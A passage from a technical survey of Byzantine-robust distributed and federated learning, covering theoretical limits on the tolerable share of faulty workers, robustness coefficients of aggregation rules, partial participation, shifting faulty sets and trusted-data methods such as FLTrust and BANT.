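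The paper also shows that training can reach the exact minimum despite differences in data when G = 0. In that case, one model is ideal for every honest worker, as can happen when a model is large enough to fit all their data. As training approaches that model, the honest gradients all shrink to zero, and so does the harm an attack can do. The guarantee still requires the faulty share to be small compared with 1/B².

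In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing's random shuffle reduces the variance only on average. An unlucky shuffle could pair every −1 with another −1, leaving the variance as high as before. They proposed nearest-neighbour mixing partly because its guarantee holds in every round.

### Whether any rule reaches the limit

The theorem shows that no method can guarantee a good model when the fraction of faulty workers exceeds 1/(2 + B²), but it doesn't show that some method works all the way up to that limit. With a rule that has robustness coefficient κ, the squared error in each round can be as large as κ(G² + B²‖∇Q(θ)‖²). If κB² is 1 or more, the error can cancel the honest gradient even far from the minimum, so Allouah and colleagues require κB² < 1 in their convergence guarantee. For a rule with the lowest conceivable coefficient, f/(n − 2f), this means f/n <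 1/(2 + B²).

In 2023, they knew of no rule with that coefficient. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) still lists only higher values for Krum, the geometric median and the trimmed mean. The Huber-type rule that Gaucher and colleagues introduced in 2026 comes closer, with a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f), which they believe is the best so far. Substituting that into κB² < 1 gives a limit of 1/(3 + 2B²). The next table compares the shares of faulty workers for which each rule has a guarantee, using the published coefficients:

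| B² | Limit for any method | Huber-type rule | Trimmed mean | Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 14% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

Training can still succeed when the share of faulty workers is above these limits. Krum with mixing has the weakest guarantee in the table, but in the one-digit experiment it did not fail until about a quarter of the workers were faulty. Some of the gap between guarantee and result comes from loose proofs, which better analysis could tighten.

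For other rules, the gap is real. Bareilles and colleagues showed that Multi-Krum's coefficient κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f), so when B² = 2, κB² < 1 cannot hold beyond 10% faulty workers. Krum without mixing has a coefficient close to 1 or higher even with one faulty worker, so for B² = 2 it has no guarantee of this kind, however many honest workers there are.

Ruan and colleagues proved that an analysis based on κ alone cannot do much better. For any κ with κB² < 1, they constructed a rule and a training problem for which the squared gradient stays on the order of κG²/(1 − κB²). They also simulated training with honest workers and a rule that always makes the largest error κ allows. The final error rose with B², and training tolerated less difference between workers' data when κ was higher. Getting closer to the limit therefore requires rules with lower coefficients, or proofs that use more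 detail about a particular rule.

The limit can be reached in one narrow case, when the honest workers outnumber the faulty ones by exactly one. The coordinate-wise median then lies within the range of the f + 1 honest values in every coordinate. The squared distance between any of f + 1 values and their average is at most f times their variance, so κ is at most f, which equals f/(n − 2f) because n − 2f is 1. This case has little practical use because κB² < 1 then requires B² to be below 1/f. With nine faulty workers out of 19, for example, B² must be below about 0.11. For larger honest majorities, no published coefficient is as low as f/(n − 2f), so it remains unknown whether training can tolerate every faulty share below 1/(2 + B²).

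## How the tolerable fraction is measured for convex and non-convex losses

Whether training tolerates a given share of faulty workers depends on what counts as a good result. That standard differs between convex and non-convex losses, so a 25% limit in one paper can mean something different from a 25% limit in another.

### What a guarantee bounds

For a strongly convex loss, a guarantee can limit the model's distance from the minimum θ\*, its excess loss or the length of its gradient. If the loss is also smooth, a limit on any one of these implies a limit on the others:

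(μ/2)‖θ − θ\*‖² ≤ Q(θ) − Q\* ≤ ‖∇Q(θ)‖²/(2μ) and ‖∇Q(θ)‖² ≤ 2L(Q(θ) − Q\*).

But each conversion can weaken the result. With L = 100 and μ = 1, an excess loss of 0.01 allows a squared gradient of up to 2, and a squared gradient of 2 guarantees only that the excess loss is at most 1, a hundred times the original. Shi and colleagues use gradient length even for strongly convex losses, and the error floor they guarantee for their accelerated method is √(L/μ) times their lower limit for any method.

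Guarantees for losses that are convex but not strongly convex bound the excess loss rather than the distance to the minimum, because the loss may be almost flat near the minimum. On the loss 0.0001θ², for example, a model 10 away from the minimum has an excess loss of only 0.01. Guarantees for losses that meet the PL condition also bound the excess loss, because these losses can have many equally good minima.

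For other non-convex losses, the usual guarantee limits only the gradient, which can be small even when the model is very bad. The loss θ²/(1 + θ²) has its minimum of 0 at θ = 0 and approaches 1 as θ moves away from 0 in either direction. At θ = 10 the loss is 0.99, close to its upper limit, but the squared gradient is about 0.000004. This model would therefore satisfy a guarantee that the squared gradient is below 0.00001. Attackers who could shift the aggregated gradient by 0.002 could keep the model there indefinitely.

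A bound on the average squared gradient over a run also does not show which round produced a good model. The server cannot compute the honest gradient, so it cannot find the round where that gradient was smallest. If it picks a round uniformly at random, the expected squared gradient at that round equals the average.

### An early benchmark

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* gave guarantees for strongly convex, convex and non-convex losses in 2018. In its setting, every worker holds N data points from the same distribution and computes exact gradients on them. The goal is a low expected loss on new data, so some error remains even when every worker is honest. With the trimmed mean, the error E in the aggregated gradient is of order

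(1/√N)(f/n + 1/√n),

ignoring logarithms and the number of parameters. The median adds a term of order 1/N. For 100 workers with 10,000 data points each, the formula gives 0.001 with no faulty workers, 0.002 with ten and 0.005 with forty. More data per worker reduces both parts of the error. Adding workers without changing the faulty share reduces only the second part.

The same E leads to a different result for each kind of loss. In the table, R is the starting distance from the minimum:

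| Loss | What the guarantee limits | Limit | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Distance from the minimum | 4E/μ | (1 + L/μ) · log(μR/2E) |
| Convex | Excess loss | about 16RE | LR/E |
| Non-convex | Shortest gradient in any round | √2 · E | 2L(Q(θ₀) − Q\*)/E² |

Halving E adds a fixed number of rounds for a strongly convex loss, doubles the total for a convex loss, and quadruples it for a non-convex loss.

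All these theorems assume smooth losses and a bounded region of possible models. For the trimmed mean, very large gradient values must also be rare, and the server must know an upper limit on the number of faulty workers. The guarantee then holds for any faulty share below one half, but the error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters and rises steeply as the faulty share approaches one half.

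The median's guarantee needs no estimate of f and allows more frequent extreme values, as long as the gradients have bounded variance and skewness. But it has a condition that matters a great deal for large models. If d is the number of parameters and S is the limit on skewness, the faulty share must satisfy

f/n + √(d · log(…)/(n − f)) + 0.47S/√N < 1/2,

where the logarithm grows slowly with the total amount of data. The square root alone must be below 1/2, so the honest workers must outnumber the parameters by more than four to one. For a neural network with a million parameters and a thousand workers, the theorem does not cover even one faulty worker.

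The paper's proof that its rate is the best possible covers only strongly convex losses and uses the problem of estimating a mean. In its test of logistic regression on handwritten digits, two of 40 workers (5%) had false labels, far below the 50 percent barrier. They cut accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% with the plain average and to 87.2% with the median.

### From one round to a whole run

Allouah and colleagues proved a more general theorem, which allows workers to hold different data and covers any rule with a robustness coefficient κ. The workers compute exact gradients, and the server uses a step size of 1/L. If g is the aggregated vector in round t, the proof has four main steps:

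1. Smoothness limits the change in loss from one step: Q(θₜ₊₁) − Q(θₜ) ≤ (‖g − ∇Q(θₜ)‖² − ‖∇Q(θₜ)‖²)/(2L). The loss therefore falls whenever the aggregation error is shorter than the honest gradient.
2. The definition of κ and (G,B)-dissimilarity limit that error: ‖g − ∇Q(θₜ)‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖∇Q(θₜ)‖².
3. Substituting this into the first inequality and rearranging gives (1 − κB²)‖∇Q(θₜ)‖² ≤ κG² + 2L(Q(θₜ) − Q(θₜ₊₁)).
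4. Averaging over T rounds cancels every loss except the first and last. The last loss is at least Q\*, so dividing by 1 − κB² shows that the average squared gradient is at most

κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(Q(θ₀) − Q\*)/((1 − κB²)T).

The first term is an error that remains however long training runs. The second shrinks as training continues, but dividing by 1 − κB² increases the number of rounds it needs to reach a given size. When κB² is 1 or more, the left side of step 3 is zero or negative, so the inequality no longer limits the gradient.

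If the loss also meets the PL condition, a small gradient implies a small excess loss, so the guarantee about the gradient becomes one about the loss. Each round multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − (μ/L)(1 − κB²) and adds at most κG²/(2L). Repeating this brings the excess loss down to a floor of at most κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)). The requirement is still κB² < 1, so the PL condition does not increase the number of faulty workers the theorem can handle.

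The next table applies the theorem to the Huber-type rule, for which κ = 2f/(n − 3f), with B² = 2 and G = 1:

| Faulty share | κB² | Floor on squared gradient | Increase in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 2.3 times |
| 13% | 0.85 | 2.9 | 6.8 times |
| 14% | 0.97 | 14 | 29 times |
| 15% | 1.09 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The guarantee becomes nearly useless before it formally ends. Between 10% and 14%, the floor rises about twentyfold.

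Allouah and colleagues also saw slower training in their experiments, but they leave open whether every robust method must slow down. Noisy gradients can make the delay worse. In Ruan and colleagues' bound for PL losses, the noise term is divided by (1 − κB²)². At κB² = 0.9, reducing that term to a given size could take 100 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many in the theorem for exact gradients.

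### How curvature lowers the limit

To use the theorem, one needs a value for B. If every honest worker's loss is convex, Allouah and colleagues show that curvature provides one:

B² ≤ 2L_max/μ − 1,

where L_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest worker's loss, and μ is the PL constant of their average. The proof splits each worker's gradient into its value at the honest minimum and the change since then. Convexity and smoothness limit the average squared change to 2L_max times the excess loss, and the PL condition limits the excess loss to ‖∇Q(θ)‖²/(2μ). The steeper the workers' losses can be relative to μ, the more their gradients can spread apart as the model moves away from the minimum.

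With this value of B², the limit for any method, 1/(2 + B²), becomes 1/(1 + 2L_max/μ). If L_max/μ is 10, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8%. If it is 100, the limit is 0.5%.

These are worst-case figures, and a particular task may tolerate far more. In the earlier example with one faulty worker out of four, the three honest losses had curvatures of 3, 0 and 0. Their average has a curvature of 1 everywhere, so its condition number L/μ is 1. But L_max/μ is 3, which gives B² ≤ 5 and a limit of 1/7. The actual B² was 2, which gives a limit of 1/4. The example also shows that the average loss can have a low condition number even when one worker's loss is much steeper than the others.

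Gaucher and colleagues cite a slightly better bound on B² from 2024, 2(L_max/μ − 1), which gives a limit of 1/20 when L_max/μ = 10. They also show that if the curvatures of any two honest losses differ by at most δ in every direction, B² is at most 2δ²/μ². For a task with L_max/μ = 100 and δ = μ, this lowers B² from 199 to 2 and raises the limit from 0.5% to 25%. A high condition number is therefore much less of a problem when the workers' losses have similar curvature, which is likely when each worker has a large sample from the same distribution.

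An operator can also increase μ by adding a penalty on large parameters to every worker's loss, although training then minimizes a different loss. If L_max = 10 and μ = 1, a penalty with curvature 1 lowers L_max/μ from 10 to 11/2 and raises the worst-case limit from 1/21 to 1/12.

### The cost of acceleration

Plain gradient descent needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the condition number, L/μ. Accelerated methods, which use earlier steps to choose the next one, need about √(L/μ), so they can be about ten times as fast when the condition number is 100. But their guarantees cover fewer faulty workers.

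Gaucher and colleagues compare the methods by treating the aggregated vector as an inexact version of the honest gradient. Plain gradient descent requires κB² to be below 1, while their accelerated method requires it to be below about √(μ/L). The final errors of the two methods are of the same order.

To translate this into shares of faulty workers, they assume that κ is proportional to f/n and that B² is about as large as L/μ:

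| Method | κB² must be below | Faulty share covered | Example with L/μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1 | μ/L | 1% |
| Gaucher and colleagues' accelerated method | (μ/L)^0.5 | (μ/L)^1.5 | 0.1% |
| Best earlier accelerated methods | μ/L | (μ/L)² | 0.01% |

The comparison leaves out constant factors, so the percentages show only how the methods rank and how fast their limits fall. It also does not prove that acceleration must reduce robustness, since the new method's limit is ten times the earlier ones in this example and better proofs might close more of the gap. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming B = 0, which makes κB² zero. According to Gaucher and colleagues, their original analysis of the aggregation error contained a mistake, and the correction is not yet public.

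Experiments by Gaucher and colleagues show the same pattern. They trained logistic regression on handwritten digits with 40 honest workers, the Huber-type rule and a very uneven split of the digits. Without faulty workers, plain gradient descent took 3,099 rounds to cut the excess loss to 0.01% of its starting value, and the accelerated method took 463. With one faulty worker, the plain method stalled at 47% of the starting excess loss and the accelerated one at 95%. With five, both models ended up worse than they started.

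### Limits in theory and in practice

Papers use "breakdown point" for at least three quantities:

- **The limit for any method.** Above a faulty share of 1/(2 + B²), no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for every problem with that B.
- **The limit of a proof.** For gradient descent with a particular rule, the theorem covers only the shares for which κB² < 1.
- **The measured limit.** This is the share at which a model's loss or accuracy collapsed in an experiment.

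For B² = 1, no method can tolerate more than 33% faulty workers. The proof covers up to 20% for the Huber-type rule and about 11% for the trimmed mean. Gaucher and colleagues put the trimmed-mean figure at about 4%, but the published coefficient does not support such a low number.

A measured limit can be higher than both theoretical ones, because real data rarely produces losses as difficult as those in an impossibility proof. It can also be lower than the largest faulty fraction a theorem covers. In the table for the Huber-type rule, the theorem still applies with 14% of workers faulty, but the error it allows is so large that the model could be useless.

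Allouah and colleagues compared theory with practice on a regression task with 20 honest workers and up to 19 faulty ones. The measured error and the theoretical bound rose similarly as the faulty share grew. Above one quarter, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, so it was no longer informative. They attribute this to loose constants in the proof. They also set κ to the largest value observed under the experiment's four attacks, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for the bound. A new attack could produce a larger κ and push the error above the bound.

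### How to run a sweep, and what it can miss

To measure where training collapses, researchers usually fix the honest workers and their data, then add faulty workers a few at a time. For each number of faulty workers f, they train a model under one or more attacks and plot the final loss or accuracy against the faulty fraction f/n.

Because a sweep covers only the attacks it includes, it can overstate how many faulty workers a rule tolerates.

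In two experiments, researchers trained logistic regression on handwritten digits while varying the share of faulty workers, and the results were very different. When each worker held images of only one digit, Allouah and colleagues' four defences withstood a faulty share of 23%. In Gaucher and colleagues' experiment, a share of 11% was enough to leave the model worse than at the start. Allouah and colleagues only reversed the sign of the gradients, while Gaucher and colleagues used a version of Baruch and colleagues' attack and searched for the strength that did the most damage. The attack may not explain the whole gap, because the defences and the splits of the data also differed.

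In both experiments, the server's aggregation rule used the correct number of faulty workers, which might be unavailable in practice. Allouah and colleagues plotted the best loss and accuracy, presumably from each run, but a server without test data could not identify the best round. Gaucher and colleagues chose their step size in runs without faulty workers, which avoided the unfair advantage of choosing it after seeing the attack.

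Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to plot. In a sweep that recorded only accuracy, the defence would probably have appeared to succeed against Baruch and colleagues' backdoor, because accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell.

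## When the number of faulty workers is unknown or changes

In most of the experiments so far, the server knew exactly how many workers were faulty. In practice, an operator would have to guess. Papers sometimes advertise a method that does not need to know f, the number of faulty workers, but a method can depend on f in three separate ways:

- Its aggregation rule may need f as an input. The trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the Huber-type rule and nearest-neighbour mixing all use an estimate, f̂, to decide how many values or vectors to discount. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not.
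- Its guarantee may hold only while f is below some limit, such as half the workers.
- Its error or training time may grow with f.

The coordinate-wise median does not need the number of faulty workers, f, as an input, but its guarantee still weakens as f grows. With 100 workers, the published upper bound on its robustness coefficient κ is 5.1 for ten faulty workers, 36 for 40 and 2,601 for 49. With 50 faulty workers, there is no finite upper bound, because the median cannot break a tie between two equal groups. Even when fewer than half the workers are faulty, an operator who does not know f does not know which bound applies.

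### The cost of a wrong estimate

If f̂ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large, for example when the trimmed mean removes too few values. Chen and colleagues proved that training can then diverge from any starting point and with any fixed step size, even when the loss satisfies the PL condition.

If f̂ is at least f, the guarantee holds but the rule may be less accurate than necessary. For any rule that tolerates f̂ faulty workers, Chen and colleagues showed that the coefficient with f actually faulty is at least

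κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

The proof adapts the earlier example of zeros and ones. This time f̂ workers send 1 and the rule must still output 0, but only f workers are faulty, and all of them sent 0. The honest average is therefore f̂/(n − f).

For 100 workers, the formula gives these lower limits on κ:

| Actually faulty | f̂ = 10 | f̂ = 30 | f̂ = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
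| 30 | no guarantee | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 49 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 24.5 |

With no faulty workers, a plain average would have no error, but a rule that tolerates 49 faulty workers can have a squared error of 96% of the honest variance, compared with 11% for one that tolerates ten. Krum with mixing comes within a factor of 84 of the lower limit, so the formula is better at describing how the error grows as a rule tolerates more faulty workers than at predicting the size of the error.

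In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) studied the case in the top row and proved that this loss of accuracy from robustness also limits how well gradient descent can do. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of their results, the trimmed mean matches the lower limit exactly in this case. The coordinate-wise median has a coefficient of 49/51 with 100 workers, and the geometric median has a coefficient of 1. Neither median needs an estimate of the number of faulty workers, but both can lose about as much accuracy as a rule with the highest possible f̂.

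Overestimating the share of faulty workers can also slow training. Shi and colleagues define the faulty share in their theorems as an estimate no smaller than the true share, and workers must compute more noisy gradients as that estimate rises.

Chen and colleagues measured the cost by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. In half of the runs, four workers were faulty and sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy for some of the estimates they tried:

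| f̂ | None faulty, similar data | None faulty, very different data | Four faulty, similar data | Four faulty, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. When workers had similar data, underestimating the number of faulty workers by one lowered accuracy by 50 points, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by less than two, so guessing high is clearly better. The choice is harder when workers have very different data, because setting f̂ to 7, which makes the trimmed mean the same as the median, lowered accuracy by 22 points when no workers were faulty. The attack was crude, and a more careful one might do more damage even when f̂ is high enough.

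### Why the server cannot simply estimate f

The server cannot always work out f from the vectors it receives, because the same vectors can fit several values of f, as in the earlier example of eight zeros and two ones. A procedure that estimates f and then aggregates is still an aggregation rule, so the lower limit on κ applies to it too.

Newer methods can adjust each worker's influence, but they still need some limit on f. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), the server learns each worker's weight in the average during training. The server takes a trial step, and the workers report their losses and gradients at the resulting model. The server then gives more weight to workers whose reported losses are low and whose gradients agree with the others'.

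The operator must still use an upper limit on the number of faulty workers to set how many workers can have any weight and how large each weight can be. With ten workers and a limit of four, the strictest setting gives six workers a weight of one sixth each. The method did better than earlier rules in tests with 40% of workers faulty, but it relies on losses that the workers report themselves, so a faulty worker can gain weight by reporting a low loss.

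### Temporary majorities

Even if the operator knows f, the faulty share can vary because servers in federated learning usually contact only a few workers each round. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are faulty and the server samples five at random. At least three of the five are faulty in 5.3% of rounds. A faulty majority is more likely than not to occur within 13 rounds, and has a 99.6% chance of occurring within 100. If the server aggregates only the vectors from that round, a single faulty majority can move the model anywhere.

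A larger sample makes this less likely. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how large it should be. If q is the faulty share of all workers, T is the number of rounds and r is the acceptable risk of a faulty majority in any of them, a sufficient sample size is about

2 ln(4T/r) / ln(1/(4q(1 − q))) + 2.

For 500 rounds and a 1% risk, the formula gives a sample of 26 workers when 10% are faulty, 57 when 20% are, and about 600 when 40% are. The sample size does not depend on the total number of workers, so sampling can save a lot of communication in a system with millions of phones. In a small system, the formula can give a larger sample than necessary. With 20 faulty workers among 100, for example, it gives 57, but a sample of 41 can never have a faulty majority.

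In an experiment with 150 workers, 30 of them faulty, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers per round. The formula gave 57, which was higher than necessary, but by less than a factor of two.

The server must also choose a rule that can handle the round with the most faulty workers. In another of Allouah and colleagues' experiments, 15 of 150 workers were faulty and the server sampled 26. A sample would contain 2.6 faulty workers on average, but the server set its rule to tolerate 11. In a round with three faulty workers, the lower limit on κ is 0.92, compared with 0.15 for a rule that tolerates only three. Larger samples narrow this gap because the faulty share varies less between rounds.

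### Clipping gradient differences

Another approach allows for rounds in which most sampled workers are faulty and limits the harm those rounds can do. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) have the server keep a running estimate of the gradient. In most rounds, each sampled worker sends only the change in its gradient since the previous model. The server shortens any change that is too long, combines the changes with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.

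Smoothness limits how much an honest gradient can change in one step, and one version of the guarantee sets the clipping threshold at twice that limit. Suppose L = 1, the step size is 0.1 and the server's estimate of the gradient is 2. The model moves by 0.2, so an honest gradient can change by at most 0.2 and the clipping threshold is 0.4. If every sampled worker is faulty, they could make the estimate −50 without clipping, but with clipping a server using the median ends the round with an estimate between 1.6 and 2.4.

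Small errors can still accumulate, so the server replaces its estimate in a small, randomly chosen fraction of rounds. In these rounds, it samples more workers and asks them for full gradients, which it does not clip. Faulty workers must be a minority of this larger sample, so if 20 of 100 workers are faulty, the server must sample at least 41. The method therefore tolerates temporary majorities of faulty workers, but the operator must still know an upper limit on f, and that limit must be below half of all workers.

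Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method with 15 honest and five faulty workers, sampling four per round. The faulty workers behaved honestly until they had a majority in the sample, at least three of the four places, and then pushed the model back to its starting point. They would have such a majority in only about 3% of rounds. Training remained stuck at the start without clipping but converged to the exact minimum with it.

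All workers had the same data in that test, which favours the method. When their data differs, the error bound is divided by the probability of a full-gradient round. Allouah and colleagues object that these rounds must be rare to keep the computation manageable. If each worker holds 1,000 data points, a full gradient might be practical in about one round in 1,000, which would make the error bound about 1,000 times as large. The thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) also analyses versions that do not compute full gradients.

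*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* avoids temporary majorities by storing every worker's last momentum vector on the server. In each round, the server combines new vectors from the sampled workers with the stored vectors of all the others, which it shrinks as they age. If 20% of all workers are faulty, they supply 20% of the vectors in every round, no matter which workers the server samples. However, the server must store a model-sized vector for each worker, which could be impractical with millions of phones.

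The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them faulty, and a 10% chance of sampling each worker in a round. It was usually the most accurate, although it did poorly with some aggregation rules. The clipping method was stable but less accurate. The theory covers far fewer faulty workers than the experiment used. In the paper's simplified example without noise, a 10% sampling rate requires a faulty share below about 0.2%. The condition is described as mild in the paper, but the experiment's faulty share was 20%, about 100 times as large.

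### When different workers become faulty

Stored vectors and momentum are less useful when the set of faulty workers changes. A chip may fail only when it is hot, or an attacker may control different machines on different days. These changes need not matter if the server ignores history. The method in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) tolerates any share of faulty machines up to slightly below one half, even when the set of faulty machines differs in every round.

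When gradients are noisy, the server needs some information from earlier rounds, and Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound shows that training can't reach the minimum if attackers can change which workers they control in every round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) examines how much these changes can be tolerated before training fails.

Worker momentum can fail when the set of faulty workers changes. With β = 0.99, a worker's momentum depends mostly on its last 100 or so gradients, so a brief fault can affect what the worker sends long after it becomes honest again. By moving between workers, an attacker can corrupt all of their momentum vectors at once. In a run of T rounds, the attacker needs to switch workers in only about √T of them, or about 100 rounds out of 10,000.

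Their alternative, DynaBRO, collects enough information within each round to do without a longer history:

1. The server draws a random number J, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at the same model, using different data.
3. The server applies a robust rule to the workers' single gradients, giving g₀. It does the same with their averages over 2ᴶ⁻¹ and 2ᴶ gradients, giving g_(J−1) and g_J.
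4. It updates the model with g₀ + 2ᴶ(g_J − g_(J−1)).

Each value j of J has probability 2⁻ʲ, which cancels the factor 2ʲ in the update. The average update is therefore g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + …, where everything cancels except the last and most accurate term. The server uses only g₀ when 2ᴶ is greater than T. In a run of 1,024 rounds, each worker computes about ten gradients per round on average, but the systematic error is about as small as if each worker had computed 1,024 per round.

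A switch between rounds does no harm, because nothing a worker sent earlier affects the next update, but a switch during a round could mix honest and faulty gradients in one worker's average. The server therefore checks whether g_J and g_(J−1) are too far apart, and uses only g₀ if they are. DynaBRO keeps its usual speed with up to about √T mid-round switches. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the share of rounds that contain one.

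One version of DynaBRO does not need an estimate of f. It finds a vector that is close to more than half of all the vectors, averages the vectors around it and adjusts its own step size. The faulty share must still be below one half, and the error still grows with that share. The server also needs to know the maximum size of the noise, all workers must sample from the same data, and the method tolerates fewer mid-round switches than the standard version.

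Dorfman and colleagues ran a test on handwritten digits in which eight of 17 workers were faulty, and they chose a new faulty set at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds. Momentum with β = 0.9 still worked well when the set changed every 20 rounds, but it got worse with faster changes. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable even when the set changed every five rounds.

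DynaBRO was also tested on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers that became faulty at random, with up to 18 (72%) faulty at once. When faults were rare and brief, momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO. When faults were more frequent or lasted longer, faulty workers formed a majority in a noticeable share of rounds, and DynaBRO did much better. DynaBRO's theorems do not cover rounds with a faulty majority, and the experiment used only one attack, so a stronger attack might still have ruined the model.

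## Using trusted data to tolerate a faulty majority

The methods described so far judge each worker by comparing it with the others, so their guarantees depend on an honest majority. A server with a small amount of clean data can instead test each update against that data. The impossibility proof relies on the server having no information apart from the workers' messages, so it does not apply when the server has trusted data.

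### Breaking the tie

Suppose group A reports the loss θ²/2 and group B reports (θ − z)²/2. Group A is honest. The server now holds a few examples from the same distribution as group A's data. Their average loss, called the trial loss, is (θ − e)²/2. Its minimum is at e instead of 0 because the sample is small. Suppose e varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

The server can compare the trial loss at 0 and at z and choose the lower. It chooses wrongly only if e is closer to z than to 0. For z = 10, that requires an error of five standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Attackers do better with a smaller z. At z = 2.4, the server chooses wrongly 12% of the time, and each mistake adds an excess loss of 2.9. The expected excess loss is then 0.33, which is about the highest an attacker can achieve with any z, whereas it had no upper limit without trusted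 data.

The server could also ignore the workers and output e, with an expected excess loss of 0.5, so the workers hardly help when the model has one parameter. But if the model has d parameters, each with the same sampling error, the server's own estimate has an expected excess loss of d/2. Choosing between the two groups still adds at most 0.33, because only the error along the line between the candidates matters. A dataset can therefore be large enough to choose between two models even if it is far too small to train one. With 1,000 parameters, the server's own estimate has an expected excess loss of 500, while choosing between the groups adds at most 0.33.

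To tolerate a faulty majority, the server has to use the trusted data to judge workers. Gaucher and colleagues also give the server an auxiliary loss that approximates the honest loss, but they use it to reduce the number of rounds. Their server still combines the workers' gradients with a robust rule, so the limit of 1/(2 + B²) on the share of faulty workers still applies.

### Early tests

Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed in 2019, gives each worker's vector v a score. The score is the drop in trial loss from a step along v alone, minus a penalty on the length of v. The server averages the n − b vectors with the highest scores, where b should be at least the number of faulty workers, f. A later version, Zeno++, replaces the drop with an approximation that is cheaper to compute. If g₀ is the gradient on the trusted data, γ the step size and c the size of the penalty, the score becomes

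γ⟨g₀, v⟩ − c‖v‖².

Cao and Lai's method, also from 2019, measures the distance between each worker's gradient and g₀. If the server knows f, it keeps the n − f closest gradients and averages them with its own. Otherwise, it needs a distance threshold.

Completing the square shows that Zeno++'s score ranks vectors by their distance from (γ/2c)g₀, which is exactly Cao and Lai's ranking when c = γ/2. When c is smaller, this point lies farther out in the same direction, so a vector's direction matters more than its length. Liu and colleagues suspect that this emphasis on direction is why Zeno did better than the distance test when they trained a neural network.

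ByGARS (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) weights each worker's gradients by a reputation score, so the server does not have to decide how many workers to drop. In an early preprint of Liu and colleagues' paper, Zhao and Wan (2023) put the error of all these methods on the order of √(d/M) for M trusted examples, which is the same rate as training on the trusted data alone.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, dispensed with both f and a threshold:

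1. The server computes its own update from a "root dataset" of about 100 examples.
2. It gives each worker a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the worker's update and its own. Negative scores become zero.
3. It rescales every worker's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

If three workers have cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.9, their weights are 75%, 25% and zero.

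FLTrust depends on each of its parts. In a test on handwritten digits with 20% of workers faulty, the full method had an error rate of 5% to 6% under every attack. Without rescaling, an attack that multiplies the faulty updates by a large factor raised the error to 94%. When negative trust scores were kept, the error was at least 90% under every attack. Adding the server's own update to the average, with a trust score of 1, also let an attack designed for FLTrust raise the error to 94%.

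### Does FLTrust need an honest majority?

Sources disagree on whether FLTrust needs an honest majority. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods that do. Nothing in its design requires one, since the server does not know the number of faulty workers and scores each worker separately. Cao and colleagues tested it with up to 95% of workers faulty. On handwritten digits, it withstood the older attacks with up to 90% faulty.

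The attack designed for FLTrust was stronger. According to the paper's summary of six datasets, FLTrust withstood it with a maximum of 60% or more of workers faulty on three datasets and about 40% on the other three. Another passage gives the limit as 90% for one of the digit datasets. The tests therefore show FLTrust tolerating a faulty majority on only some tasks.

Its theorem does not settle the matter, although it covers "an arbitrary number of malicious clients". It limits the model's distance from the best model to a multiple of the previous round's distance, plus a constant. At the step size in the proof, the multiple is at least

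√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + μ/L,

which is always greater than 1. With L/μ = 10, it is about 1.10, so the bound grows by 10% each round. The same argument fails at every other step size. It allows the aggregated gradient to be wrong by up to twice the length of the true gradient, and an error that large can reverse the step.

Molodtsov and colleagues' own experiments do not support their description either. In a test with five hospitals, the type of attack mattered more than whether the attackers had a majority. FLTrust tolerated flipped labels at 60% of the hospitals but failed against Baruch and colleagues' attack at 40%.

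### BANT: weights from the drop in trial loss

Molodtsov and colleagues combined Zeno's test with continuous weights in a method called BANT. For each gradient gᵢ, the server calculates how much a step along it would lower the trial loss Q̂:

Dᵢ = Q̂(θ) − Q̂(θ − γgᵢ).

It replaces negative drops with zero and divides by their sum, so that the workers' shares add up to 1. Worker i's weight is then

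wᵢ ← (1 − β)wᵢ + β · (worker i's share),

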